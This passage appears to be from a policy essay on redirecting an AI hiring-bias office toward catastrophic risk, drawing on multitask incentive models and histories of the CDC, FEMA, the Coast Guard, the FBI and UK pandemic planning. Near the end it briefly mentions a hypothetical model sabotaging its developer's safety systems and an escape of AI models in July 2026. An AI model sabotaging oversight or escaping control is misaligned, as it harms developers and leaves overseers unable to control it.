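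In the model, a "principal" employs an "agent" who splits effort between tasks. For the hiring office, let t₁ be effort on audits and t₂ effort on preventing an AI disaster. This effort brings the public a benefit B and costs the staff C in fatigue and lost time. The principal sees only a count of audits, which equals t₁ plus some random noise, and pays a reward a for each unit counted, on top of a fixed salary. Staff increase each kind of effort until a little more would cost them as much as it earns:

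C₁ = a for audits, and C₂ = 0 for prevention.

Here C₁ and C₂ are the costs to staff of a little more effort on each task. They do some prevention work without a reward because the model allows people to enjoy work up to a point. The best reward for audits is then

a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one makes the other more tiring. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much prevention work staff give up for each extra unit of auditing. The first bracket is therefore the value of the extra auditing minus the value of the prevention it displaces. The second bracket shrinks the reward if the count is noisy (σ² is the variance of the noise) or staff dislike uncertain pay (r measures how much).

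In an invented example, a team with no bonus spends 40 days a month on audits and 40 on prevention, and each extra day of auditing takes half a day from prevention. A bonus that adds 20 days of auditing therefore removes 10 days of prevention. If a day of each task is worth the same, the public gains. If a day of prevention is worth twice as much as a day of auditing, the public gains nothing, although the team works ten more days. The best bonus is then zero, even if the audit count is perfectly accurate. If prevention is worth more still, the formula gives a negative reward, so the principal should discourage audits.

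This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same time and energy. If auditing made it easier to test models for danger, C₁₂ would be negative and a reward for audits would increase both kinds of work. Kolt sees biased software as an early case of the alignment problem, which suggests some overlap between the tasks. But their methods differ so much that they probably compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give the extreme case of a builder remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, and the job is worthless without some care, a fixed fee is best because any bonus for speed would draw all the builder's effort away from care. The second condition doesn't hold for the hiring office, because its audits would help job applicants even if it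 did nothing about catastrophes.

### How the Forest Service kept counting timber

Legislators can reward or punish a whole agency through its budget, its jurisdiction and unpleasant hearings, as Biber (2009) points out in *Too Many Things to Do*. So although civil servants seldom earn a bonus per audit, a budget committee that asks every year how many audits an agency completed is in effect setting a reward for audits.

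Biber, a law professor, uses the multitask model to explain why American agencies neglect some of the goals Congress gives them. He expects an agency to underperform on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easy to measure. This can happen even if the agency shares all its principal's goals, provided the principal isn't sure of that and relies on measurements.

His main case is the US Forest Service, which Congress first told to protect water supplies and produce timber. Laws passed in 1960 and 1976 added or strengthened duties toward wildlife, recreation and scenery. Yet logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s. The agency's planning rules set numerical targets for timber and much vaguer standards for most other goals, and managers judged foresters by whether they met their timber quotas. In the 1970s biologists began to warn that logging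 old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the agency was slow to collect information about the bird.

Better measurement would have helped, but Biber gives several reasons why an agency may not develop it. Some things are too expensive to count. One researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking yearly changes in one major bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Other things, such as the beauty of a landscape, are matters of judgement. An agency also needs a clear mission to attract people who could earn more elsewhere. The Forest Service had built its mission around professional foresters, whose training centred on timber.

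The case doesn't isolate the effect of measurement, because congressional committees and the Reagan administration also pressed for more logging, and part of the agency's budget came from timber sales. Still, it is a discouraging precedent for adding catastrophe prevention to the hiring office's statute and expecting the staff to rebalance their work, especially because averted disasters, unlike wildlife, can't be counted.

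### Why a second mission can weaken both

Officials also work hard to build a reputation that helps their careers. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models this motive and finds that giving an agency several missions weakens the motive, especially if the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which ones the agency is really pursuing. For example, if the hiring office completed 200 audits instead of its usual 400, its head could say that the staff had been busy with frontier models. Outsiders could not easily tell whether this was true, so the office's performance would have less effect on its head's reputation.

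In a later essay, *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2022), Tirole applies the argument to proposals that central banks should fight climate change and competition authorities should pursue wider social goals. He worries that these bodies lack the staff for such work, and that if many agencies share a responsibility, nobody is really in charge of it. He also describes "mission substitution", in which an agency without extra resources moves effort from its core task to the new one, especially if the new task matters to politicians who influence its leaders' careers.

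This is the opposite of what happened at the Forest Service, where the old task crowded out the new ones. Which task suffers depends on what the politicians overseeing the agency reward. In the months after a frightening AI incident, the hiring office might neglect job applicants to please legislators who wanted action on frontier models. Once their attention faded, legislators would again find it easiest to ask about the yearly audit count, and staff would drift back to audits.

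Tirole accepts that unforeseen events can justify an agency going beyond its mission. He thinks central banks were right to improvise in banking and sovereign debt crises when politicians were deadlocked, but he says climate change and inequality no longer count as unforeseen. By the same reasoning, the hiring office could defend an emergency response to a new kind of AI incident, but it would have a weaker case a year later, after the legislature had been given time to act.

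Tirole also gives an example of an old power that was used on a new problem. In 2021 the European Commission penalised German carmakers for colluding to avoid cleaning their diesel exhaust as well as they could. It used competition law, which exists largely to protect consumers, although research that Tirole cites found that car buyers had benefited from the collusion. For instance, the companies had agreed on small tanks for the cleaning fluid, which left more room in the boot. Tirole thinks the outcome was right but the process bizarre, since environmental ministries should have enforced the pollution rules. Someone worried about catastrophe may accept an odd process. But the case depended on collusion, so a competition authority could not bring the same case against a company that trains a dangerous model by itself.

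### Staff who care about the existing policy

The builder's fixed fee works because, up to a point, the builder has no preference about how to divide the time and will follow the owner's wishes. Staff at a public agency may have strong preferences about how to divide their time.

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a civil service made up of "zealots", who care about the policy they work on, and "slackers", who care only about pay and effort. In the first of two periods, a new official decides whether to spend time and effort becoming an expert. Much of this expertise, such as knowledge of the agency's records and the details of its rules, is useful only inside the agency. The official then decides whether to stay for the second period or take a better-paid job elsewhere. The legislature can't offer a bonus for expertise, but it can give experts more discretion over policy.

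Slackers never become experts, because they don't value discretion and intend to leave. Zealots will make the effort to become experts if they expect to keep their jobs and have enough influence over something they care about. The legislature must therefore choose between officials without expertise who simply carry out instructions and experts who bend policy toward their own views. Neutral experts, the traditional ideal of the civil service, don't appear in any equilibrium of the model.

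Gailmard and Patty's argument extends to an agency that changes its task, though they don't model one. The people who know most about hiring audits are probably the ones who care most about discrimination, and they have accepted lower pay in return for influence over it. Influence over frontier models may matter little to them. After a reassignment, some would leave for better-paid work and others would use their discretion to keep working on bias. New recruits would also have less reason to master the office's work if they had just seen the legislature take it away from their predecessors. In the model, officials are less willing to acquire expertise when their future in the job is less secure.

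A new frontier office would face the same choice. It could attract people who care about catastrophic risk by giving them secure jobs and real influence, but they would bring their own opinions about which AI models to restrict. The model also implies that discretion can make up for only a limited gap in pay. If outside salaries are far enough above government salaries, even zealots don't invest. With private AI salaries as high as Winter and Bullock report, the gap could be too large for either kind of office. One difference is that much of the skill needed to test AI models is also valuable outside government, so people would learn it without any promise of influence, but an agency would find it harder to keep them.

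Expertise is therefore a long-term investment that takes staff effort now and brings a benefit only if they stay. Legislators may also have little reason to invest in it. *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (Huber and McCarty 2004) models governments whose agencies have little capacity. In the model, officials in such agencies have weaker incentives to comply with the law, so politicians find it harder to get what they want from them. The politicians also have little incentive to reform the agencies, which can leave a government stuck with low capacity. The model concerns whole political systems rather than one weak office in a capable state, but it suggests that a redirected office that cannot at first judge frontier AI models may not improve just because everyone can see the problem.

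### Biber's remedies

Biber says a legislature can address neglected goals in several ways, including by making the most important decisions itself. Congress did this in the Wilderness Act of 1964, which took away agencies' power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Since then Congress has had to pass dozens of statutes to add areas or change how agencies manage them. A legislature would find it much harder to decide case by case whether a company may release a frontier model, because new models appear so quickly.

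A legislature can also split the agency. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because critics said that its work developing nuclear power made it a poor safety regulator. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a theoretical reason for such splits. If an employer can divide tasks freely between two identical workers, one should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, along with strong incentives, and the other should get the tasks that are hardest to measure. For the hiring office, this would mean a separate frontier unit with its own staff and no audit targets.

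Biber warns that many goals are too closely connected to separate. He writes that it would be silly to put different agencies in charge of logging, grazing and recreation on the same land. Tests for dangerous capabilities and hiring audits are easier to separate, since they mostly concern different companies and different stages of a model's life. But the two units would still disagree about open models. Tirole notes that agencies arguing for opposing goals need a referee, such as a prime minister.

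Another remedy is to change the agency's culture. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Biber thinks its most important effect may have been that agencies hired biologists and other specialists to write the studies, and that these people gradually changed how their colleagues thought. A duty to publish risk assessments of frontier models could bring model testers into the hiring office in the same way. It could also fail as the environmental law sometimes has, if the specialists are isolated within the agency or outside contractors write the assessments.

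Finally, a second agency can watch the first. It may only comment on the first agency's decisions (Biber's "agency as lobbyist"), or it may have the power to block them ("agency as regulator"). Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, other agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to make sure their actions don't drive a species to extinction. Stronger powers protect the neglected goal better but bring more delay and litigation. This arrangement would let the hiring office keep its current role while a body with technical staff checked its decisions about dangerous models.

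*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) links having more programmes to worse performance at US agencies, but also warns that its "classic remedies", ranking goals or separating them, can lead to neglect or poor coordination.

### An invented comparison

Whether to redirect an office or start afresh also depends on time. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the choice works.

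A new body takes 36 months to begin adequate oversight of frontier models. Redirecting the hiring office takes 12 months if its old powers fit the new task. If they don't, everyone finds out only at the end of those 12 months, and the legislature then spends 36 months building the new body anyway, for a total of 48. Let q be the chance that the powers fit. The expected time for redirecting is

12q + 48(1 − q) = 48 − 36q months.

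Redirecting takes less than 36 months on average if q is greater than one third. It takes 30 months at q = 0.5 and almost 41 at q = 0.2. The threshold is the time lost in a failed attempt divided by the time needed for a new body, or 12/36, so its low value depends on the assumption that a failed attempt is short compared with building from nothing.

The threshold for q would be lower still if failure were discovered sooner. If a court or a government lawyer could settle after three months whether the existing powers fit, a failed attempt would take 39 months in total, and redirecting would be faster on average whenever q exceeded one ninth. A quick legal test therefore helps a lot, though it can't show whether the staff can do the work.

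The average time is also a good guide only if each month of delay is equally harmful, because it doesn't show the risk of being late. At q = one third, both plans take 36 months on average. If the danger arrives in month 24, redirecting gives a one in three chance of being ready, and the new body gives none. Redirecting gives the same chance if the danger arrives in month 40, but by then the new body is certain to be ready.

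Even a fairly short delay by opponents can change the result. If lawsuits and hearings add six months to redirecting whether or not it works, q must exceed one half for redirecting to be faster on average. A 12-month delay raises the threshold to two thirds, and with a 24-month delay redirecting can never be faster. These figures assume that nobody obstructs the new body. If opponents add six months to each plan, the threshold is 18/42, or about 43 per cent. Equal delays still shift the comparison towards the new body, because they lengthen redirecting, the shorter plan, by a larger proportion.

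All these versions assume that the redirected office does the job as well as a new body would, but the models of divided effort and reluctant staff suggest that it may not. Suppose it gives 80 per cent as much protection. Over five years, the new body provides 24 months of full protection. A successful redirection provides 48 months at 80 per cent, equal to 38.4 full months, while a failed one leaves 12. Redirecting is then better if q exceeds about 45 per cent. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of quality and for a ten-year period.

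| Quality of the redirected office, compared with a new body | Chance of fit needed, over five years | Chance of fit needed, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 38 per cent | 48 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 45 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 71 per cent | Redirecting is never better |
| 50 per cent | Redirecting is never better | Redirecting is never better |

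The longer period is less favorable to redirection because a new body's higher quality has more time to make up for its late start. The table assumes that the redirected office never improves and that the legislature never replaces it. It also leaves out the harm to job applicants while staff work on something else. Including that harm would raise every threshold.

A legislature could instead start both efforts at once. If the two don't interfere with each other, the expected time is 12q + 36(1 − q), or 36 − 24q months. This is shorter than waiting for the new body whenever q is above zero, although it costs more money. Even a second-rate office would be useful between months 12 and 36, and the new body could then take over.

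But the two efforts would probably compete for the same few specialists, which could delay the new body. If q is one third and a redirected office is as good as a new body, starting both is worthwhile as long as the delay is less than 12 months. If the redirected office is half as good, the limit falls to just under five months.

The plan also requires the legislature to keep funding the new body after the hiring office has started work. Tirole warns that new duties for an agency can give a government an excuse not to act itself. If legislators cancelled the new body because the hiring office seemed to be handling the problem, the country would be left for years with an office that was meant to be temporary.

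## Case histories of agencies turned to a new threat

Governments have often asked an agency built for one danger to deal with another. The histories of three American agencies and of British pandemic planning show how long such changes took and what happened to the older work. These cases involved disease, storms and terrorism, but as with the hiring office, the existing staff, equipment and plans suited a different threat.

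### The malaria programme that became the CDC

In 1942 the US Public Health Service set up Malaria Control in War Areas to protect soldiers training in the American South-East, where malaria was still common. The programme was due to close after the war, according to an article on the history site Bunk, but Joseph Mountin, a Public Health Service physician, decided that it should work on more than malaria. On 1 July 1946 it became the Communicable Disease Center, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

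The new centre was responsible for every communicable disease except tuberculosis and venereal disease, which had their own units in Washington. It kept its Atlanta base and some of the malaria office's training and investigation work, as the CDC Bulletin's *Development of Communicable Disease Center* (1946) announced. It also kept the malaria office's staff. The centre had fewer than 400 employees, mostly engineers and entomologists, according to a CDC anniversary history (1996). Mountin believed that the centre would survive only if it became strong in epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through a population. But epidemiologists were scarce, and Alexander Langmuir, who would lead that work, arrived only in 1949.

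Within months Langmuir started a programme to track disease cases systematically. The CDC was still spending more on malaria, its first task, than on anything else, but the programme confirmed his suspicion that the disease had long since disappeared. The March of Dimes did not need to count cases to learn that its first task was over.

When the Korean War began in 1950, officials feared that an enemy might spread disease on purpose. Langmuir, who knew more about biological warfare than anyone else in the Public Health Service, used that fear to create the Epidemic Intelligence Service. Its officers agreed to serve for two years wherever the CDC sent them. They would investigate ordinary outbreaks while watching for an attack. The first class arrived in 1951.

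The main resistance came from the leaders of the Public Health Service, who cared more about research at the National Institutes of Health and took little interest in the CDC in Atlanta. Emory University gave the CDC land for a headquarters in 1947, but construction did not start for more than a decade. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in three countries, describes how the young agency had to persuade Congress, the Public Health Service and the states to pay for its work and hand over powers. The CDC won them over with expert advice, laboratory services and quick help during outbreaks. Fear of biological warfare also strengthened its case.

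Two emergencies then secured the CDC's future. In 1955, soon after the Salk vaccine went into use, some vaccinated children developed polio. Investigators traced the cases to contaminated vaccine from one Californian laboratory, which allowed inoculation to resume. In 1957 the CDC tracked a huge influenza epidemic. It had gone from malaria office to established epidemic agency in about ten years.

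The CDC later helped eradicate smallpox, a project that cost the United States only $32 million, and in 1981 it published the first report of the disease now known as AIDS. It also made serious mistakes. In 1957 it took over the Tuskegee study, in which researchers had left black men with syphilis untreated, and continued it until press reports caused an outcry in 1972. The CDC drew criticism again for its part in a 1976 national vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials stopped the campaign after some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

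The Epidemic Intelligence Service is the most attractive precedent for an AI office that would prepare for catastrophe while doing everyday work. Its officers could practise on ordinary outbreaks because much of the method is the same for a bad batch of vaccine, a winter epidemic or a biological attack. They find out who fell ill, when, and what those people had in common. The closest match for AI would be an office that investigated accidents of all kinds. But the service's success against polio and influenza does not show that it could have coped with the kind of biological attack people feared in 1951.

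### FEMA, from nuclear war to hurricanes

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grew out of programmes to protect Americans from nuclear attack. In 1948 the head of civil defence planning proposed an organisation that would help after natural disasters even if war never came. But the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Korean War followed, and federal preparedness agencies concentrated on nuclear attack for two decades, as Roberts (2004) recounts in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*. They still dealt with floods and storms, but with far fewer resources.

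President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 by combining the Pentagon's civil defence agency with more than 100 disaster programmes, which answered to 20 congressional committees. To avoid a fight, he let each programme bring its political appointees into the new agency. One participant compared this to making a cake with the milk still in the bottle and the eggs still in the carton. President Reagan's first FEMA director, Louis Giuffrida, then tried to make the agency a power in national security. His staff drew up a secret plan for martial law that would have put FEMA in charge of the country in a crisis. The attorney general objected, and Giuffrida resigned in 1985 during a fraud investigation.

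In August 1992 Hurricane Andrew left 160,000 people homeless in Florida. FEMA owned advanced satellite phones, but its national security division controlled them, and the hurricane team resorted to buying walkie-talkies from Radio Shack. Three days after the storm, the county's emergency director asked reporters, "Where the hell is the cavalry on this one?" A study that Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration found that national security work took up about 38 per cent of FEMA's staff and 27 per cent of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund. Of its 3,000 full-time employees, 1,900 held security clearances.

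James Lee Witt, who had run emergency services in an Arkansas county, became director of FEMA in 1993 and made "all hazards" its guiding principle. FEMA now put programmes that would help in any disaster ahead of those designed for only one kind. Witt closed the national security directorate, moved more than 100 defence and security staff to other jobs and cut ten posts reserved for presidential appointees. That summer FEMA sent communications vehicles once reserved for national security to floods in the Midwest. In 1994 Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act, and FEMA moved almost $200 million of defence-related money to natural disasters and all-hazards work.

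Most of what FEMA needed was therefore already inside the agency. Witt also interpreted FEMA's broad, vague statutes to let staff send supplies before a storm struck. Previous directors could have tried the same thing, and Roberts thinks they held back because they lacked resources. William Cumming, a retired FEMA lawyer, disputed the story about hoarded equipment. He told Roberts that the agency had let disaster teams use national security assets since 1984, and that the real problem was too little money and staff for both jobs.

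Surprisingly few people outside the agency fought to keep FEMA's civil defence work, because the Cold War had ended and the armed services committees had lost interest in it. Witt visited the chairs of all 20 committees with a stake in the agency and asked a congressman who wanted to abolish FEMA to give him one year. He could offer politicians quick help after floods, which they valued because voters noticed it. Congress repealed the Civil Defense Act about eighteen months after Witt arrived, and President Clinton soon suggested that FEMA might be the most popular agency in the federal government.

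The reform left FEMA ill-suited to dealing with terrorism, though this became clear only later. FEMA turned down a chance to train local emergency workers for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, and the Defense and Justice departments took on the training instead. A former civil defence official said he had twice asked Witt to do more about terrorism, and that Witt refused because the agency lacked the resources. Witt remembered it differently and said he had asked the attorney general to move the Justice Department's programme to FEMA. Between 1998 and 2001, a national commission looked for an agency to lead domestic security and found FEMA's culture and abilities inadequate.

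### FEMA after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 brought pressure to change direction again. In March 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies. A team working for the White House drafted a 53-page national response plan that promised a new approach and listed natural disasters as only one of five kinds of emergency. State and local officials objected that they had already invested in the existing plans and terms. The planners gave way and produced an 11-page version that kept the all-hazards approach and added terrorism to it.

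In 2004, Roberts took this as evidence that FEMA's good reputation had protected its mission, but he warned that the protection might not last. The director no longer reported directly to the president, and much of the new emergency funding was reserved for terrorism.

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and FEMA's response was slow and badly coordinated. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Roberts argued that money was not the main problem, since grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters had risen slightly since 2001, but attention was scarcer. States and cities had been planning for terrorist attacks, where the police take charge because the site is a crime scene, and many had not refined their plans for storms, where rescue comes first. Experienced managers had left FEMA, and its director, Michael Brown, had previously worked for the International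 Arabian Horse Association. Against Brown's advice, the Department of Homeland Security had moved preparedness grants out of FEMA, which separated the people who planned for disasters from those who responded to them.

A year before Katrina, officials from 50 organisations rehearsed for a very similar storm in an exercise called Hurricane Pam. The scenario predicted that 100,000 people would fail to leave New Orleans. FEMA's funding for the exercise ended before the officials had settled how to handle evacuation or a breakdown in communications, and their plan left many questions "to be determined".

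Katrina is weaker evidence against the merger than it first seems, because some levees were badly built and the city ordered the evacuation too late. Roberts thinks the storm would have been costly even under Witt, and traces some of the trouble to the 1990s, when FEMA acquired so many specialised grant programmes that its all-hazards approach began to break down.

People still disagree about whether FEMA should stay in the Department of Homeland Security. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), former FEMA administrator Pete Gaynor called removing it "a gigantic distraction" from other reforms. The department has attached immigration conditions to disaster grants, according to the think tank CEPR. A parent department can thus redirect an agency's money toward the department's own priorities without changing the agency's mission.

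### What happened to the Coast Guard's older duties

The clearest evidence that a new mission can displace old ones comes from the Coast Guard, another part of Homeland Security. It rescues boaters, enforces fishing rules, inspects ships for safety and tries to prevent oil spills. In the two years before September 2001, its boats, ships and aircraft spent an average of 62 per cent of their mission hours on duties unrelated to homeland security. Afterwards, the Coast Guard also had to escort vessels into port and guard against attack.

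*Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) reports how much the Coast Guard cut its other work as it turned to security. In the year to March 2003, its boats, ships and aircraft spent a third fewer hours protecting marine life than in the previous reporting period. Hours on marine safety fell by 43 per cent, and hours on environmental protection by 64 per cent. By 2005, hours on security had risen by 1,200 per cent.

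The Coast Guard joined the Department of Homeland Security only in March 2003, so the merger can't have caused the first steep fall in its older work. That fall came from giving the Coast Guard urgent new work without enough extra boats and people. Cuéllar argues that the merger then made the shift harder to reverse, because the department's leaders knew that people would judge them mainly on terrorism. By the department's figures, the share of its resources going to anything other than homeland security fell from 40 per cent in 2003 to 10 per cent in 2006. The Coast Guard later reported small increases in some of the older work.

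Congress had tried to prevent this. A House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department, and the final law included provisions to protect its older missions. But the law also let the department's secretary shift resources between tasks, and the government did not create an office in the department to advocate for safety and the environment, as it did for privacy. This suggests that a statute telling the hiring office to continue its bias audits would do little without money and staff that nobody could reassign.

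Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, go further and argue that the White House partly wanted this result. President Bush at first opposed a new department, then proposed one much larger than anyone else had suggested and promised it would need no additional money. Agencies with new security duties would therefore have to take resources from their older work, some of which the administration cared little about. Cohen and colleagues admit they can't establish how deliberate this was, but their argument doesn't depend on motive. Legislators and employees could see at the time that the merger threatened the older duties.

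A security label can also help domestic work. *'Securing' the Nation* (Cuéllar 2009) shows that presidents once used the vagueness of the word "security" to build support for social welfare and regulation through the Federal Security Agency, which Franklin Roosevelt created in 1939. Roosevelt moved the Public Health Service into it from the Treasury, where health had been a low priority. The difference was that Roosevelt wanted to strengthen the domestic work. If an AI bias office moved into a security department, its audits would depend heavily on whether its new superiors wanted them to continue.

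### The FBI's turn to preventing terrorism

Before September 2001, agents of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) mostly investigated crimes that had already happened, so that prosecutors could win convictions. They usually handled terrorism cases the same way. *Spying Blind* (Zegart 2007) examines why the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) adapted so little when terrorism grew after the Cold War. It reviews more than 300 recommendations for reforming intelligence and traces what the two agencies did about terrorism between 1991 and 2001.

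The search for Khalid al-Mihdhar is one of Zegart's main examples. In January 2000 the CIA watched him attend an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia and learned that he held a multiple-entry US visa. He used it to enter the country, where he got a driving licence and took flying lessons. The FBI started looking for him only weeks before he helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In an interview for Truthdig's *America’s Dysfunctional Intelligence Agencies*, Zegart explained that the FBI gave such cases to a single office, so there was no nationwide hunt. Agents advanced their careers by winning convictions, and intelligence work ranked lower, so the search went to the least experienced investigator. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this, since convictions are easier to count than prevented attacks.

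After the attacks, the FBI made prevention its first priority. It moved 518 agents to counterterrorism, largely from drug cases, and hired 900 new agents during 2002, according to a news report that Roberts cites. It did not need to wait for Congress to rewrite its basic powers. Much of its existing capacity was also useful for counterterrorism. An agent who can run an informant or follow payments in a drug case can do the same in a terrorism case, and the FBI already had offices across the country.

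Changing what agents regarded as a good result proved harder. A detective wants to arrest a suspect and close the case, but an intelligence officer may prefer to leave the suspect free and find out whom he meets. Some reformers wanted to create a separate domestic intelligence service, like Britain's MI5, rather than redirect the FBI. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, advised against this and recommended that the FBI create a specialised national security workforce in which agents and analysts could make a career.

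The change was slow. UCLA Spotlight's *Why US Spy Agencies Failed to Adapt* reported that in 2007 Zegart thought American intelligence agencies had improved but still had not learned the vital lessons of the attacks. In 2015 a later commission, which Congress had asked to review the FBI's progress, found that the bureau had advanced but that its analysis and recruitment of secret sources still lagged behind its police work. By then the FBI had been trying to change for more than 13 years, with large budgets and strong support from presidents of both parties.

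The older work suffered too. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2005 that the FBI had opened about 45 per cent fewer criminal cases in 2004 than in 2000. The drop shows how large the shift was, but not how many crimes went without investigation, since local police or other federal agencies may have taken some of the cases. The benefit is much harder to measure. The United States suffered no attack on the scale of 2001 in the following two decades, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the FBI.

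### Britain's plan for influenza

British officials had spent years preparing for a pandemic when Covid-19 arrived in early 2020. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, collected more than 200 witness statements for the report and heard 68 witnesses in public.

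The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. A coronavirus pandemic "was foreseeable", according to the report (quoted in The National, 2024), but planners did not widen the strategy to cover one before one arrived. Officials virtually abandoned the strategy when they first tried to use it.

The old and new threats looked very similar. Influenza and Covid-19 are both viral infections that people catch mostly by breathing near each other, and both can fill hospitals. The strategy failed because planners had given too little thought to preventing a disease from spreading, as opposed to coping with the illness it caused. In particular, Britain had no system it could quickly expand for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected. Such a system would be useful against many diseases, including some strains of influenza.

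Hallett credits people more than plans with sparing the country something worse. Health workers, civil servants, scientists and council staff took on unfamiliar work, and researchers developed vaccines. Skilled staff adapted to the new virus even though the strategy could not. This gives some reason to expect that an AI agency's employees could be reused for a new threat, but little reason to expect the same of its manuals.

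Several things had kept the old plan in place. Responsibility was spread over so many bodies that Hallett calls the system "labyrinthine". Ministers often had no training in emergencies and heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion, and advisers did not feel free enough to dissent. Officials had also run a series of exercises between 2003 and 2018 but, like officials in New Orleans after the Hurricane Pam exercise, often failed to act on what they learned.

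No powerful group seems to have defended influenza planning against a rival. Extending the strategy to coronaviruses would not have required anyone to lose much, and ministers could have ordered a new one without fighting a legislature. Yet the plan stayed the same for nine years. According to a commentary by Duncan Robertson, the formal pandemic plan still dated from before Covid-19 when the inquiry reported in July 2024. About 230,000 people in Britain had died of the disease. Hallett thinks better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost, but does not estimate how much.

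She recommends a new strategy for civil emergencies of every kind and a national exercise at least every three years. Such exercises would be a cheap precaution for an AI office too. If its staff rehearsed one incident in which a customer misused a model and another in which a model sabotaged its developer's safety systems, they would soon find out whether their powers and skills covered both.

### Comparing the changes

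FEMA changed direction twice, so the four histories contain five attempted or missed changes. The table sets them side by side.

| Change | Likeness of old and new tasks | Leaders' discretion | Loss to users of the older work | When disaster struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, 1946 to 1957 | High, since both needed fieldwork against disease | Wide, but little money | Almost none, because malaria had gone | Fear of attack came first, then epidemics during the change |
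| FEMA, 1993 | High, since the same equipment and staff could help | Wide | Civil defence lost staff and money | Before |
| FEMA, 2003 | Mixed, since rescue is common to both but police work is not | Less than before | Disaster planning lost attention and experienced staff | Before, and again in 2005 |
| FBI, from 2001 | Mixed, since the skills were similar but the aims differed | Wide over staff | Fewer criminal investigations | Before |
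| Britain, 2011 to 2020 | High, since both threats were respiratory viruses | Wide, but unused | None, since nobody made the change | Before officials had changed the plan |

Similar tasks helped agencies turn to a new threat. The CDC's officers and Witt's disaster teams had methods that worked for several threats. A similar subject was not enough in Britain, where the strategy covered the right kind of threat but too narrow a set of responses. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of an AI office's daily work would be useful in a different emergency.

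Discretion seems to have been necessary, since Witt's reading of vague statutes and the FBI's transfer of agents both depended on it. But British ministers had as much discretion as anyone and did not change the plan. Witt and Langmuir also knew what they wanted and had allies. Witt adopted reforms that emergency managers and academics had already worked out, and Langmuir had Mountin's support.

The two most successful changes also both moved staff toward work that gave them regular practice and visible results, and grateful users soon defended them. In 1993 FEMA moved from preparing for nuclear war to dealing with floods and hurricanes, which happen every year. The Epidemic Intelligence Service began with a fear of biological attack but spent its time on ordinary outbreaks. People who want AI regulators to concentrate on catastrophe are asking for the opposite move, toward events that are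 rare or have never happened. The Coast Guard, the FBI and FEMA after 2001 made moves of that kind, and all three did less of their older work as a result.

When agencies turned to a new threat, the people who relied on their earlier work lost little if the old threat had faded. Malaria had disappeared from the United States, for example, and the Soviet Union had collapsed. People had more to lose where the old threat continued, since boaters still needed rescuing after 2001 and hurricanes kept coming. Bias in hiring is also a continuing problem, so redirecting AI regulation away from it could hurt the people it protects.

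Most of the changes followed disasters, which gave leaders money and political support that warnings had not. Zegart's 300 recommendations mostly date from before the attacks, and commissions had spent years criticising FEMA's neglect of terrorism. This is the most worrying pattern for catastrophic risk, because a society might not recover well enough from the first disaster to learn from it. A frightening near miss might also prompt change. Fear of biological attack during the Korean War helped to build the Epidemic Intelligence Service without any such attack on American soil, and the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 could have a similar effect.

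The time these changes took is also discouraging. Only FEMA's 1993 change took about a year, and its staff were returning to disasters they already handled. The CDC needed about a decade, and the FBI still had serious gaps after 13 years. At that pace, redirecting an AI office would take longer than building a new body did in the earlier hypothetical comparison. New bodies can be slow too. Carter's FEMA was formally new in 1979 and still did not work well in 1992.

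### Why these histories can't settle the question

Famous cases are a poor sample because people write books about agencies that triumphed or failed in public, and seldom about those that changed their work quietly and did it tolerably well. Many wartime offices closed on schedule in the 1940s, and some of them may have had an official who argued for a wider mission, as Mountin did for the malaria office, but lost. Without knowing about those failed attempts, nobody can say what share of such attempts succeed.

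The effect of Witt's reforms is also hard to isolate, because there was no second FEMA that kept its national security division and faced the same storms. FEMA spent more on disaster relief in the 1990s than before, often in places that mattered to the president's re-election, and Roberts notes that Witt was lucky to face no catastrophic disaster in eight years. Roberts measured FEMA's reputation partly by counting favorable and unfavorable newspaper editorials, which are only indirect evidence of how well the agency worked. Some of the improvement in disaster response came before Witt. Hurricane Camille killed more than 250 people in 1969, while the similar Hurricane Andrew killed 36 in 1992, when FEMA was at its least popular. Roberts credits better emergency management, much of it in states and cities.

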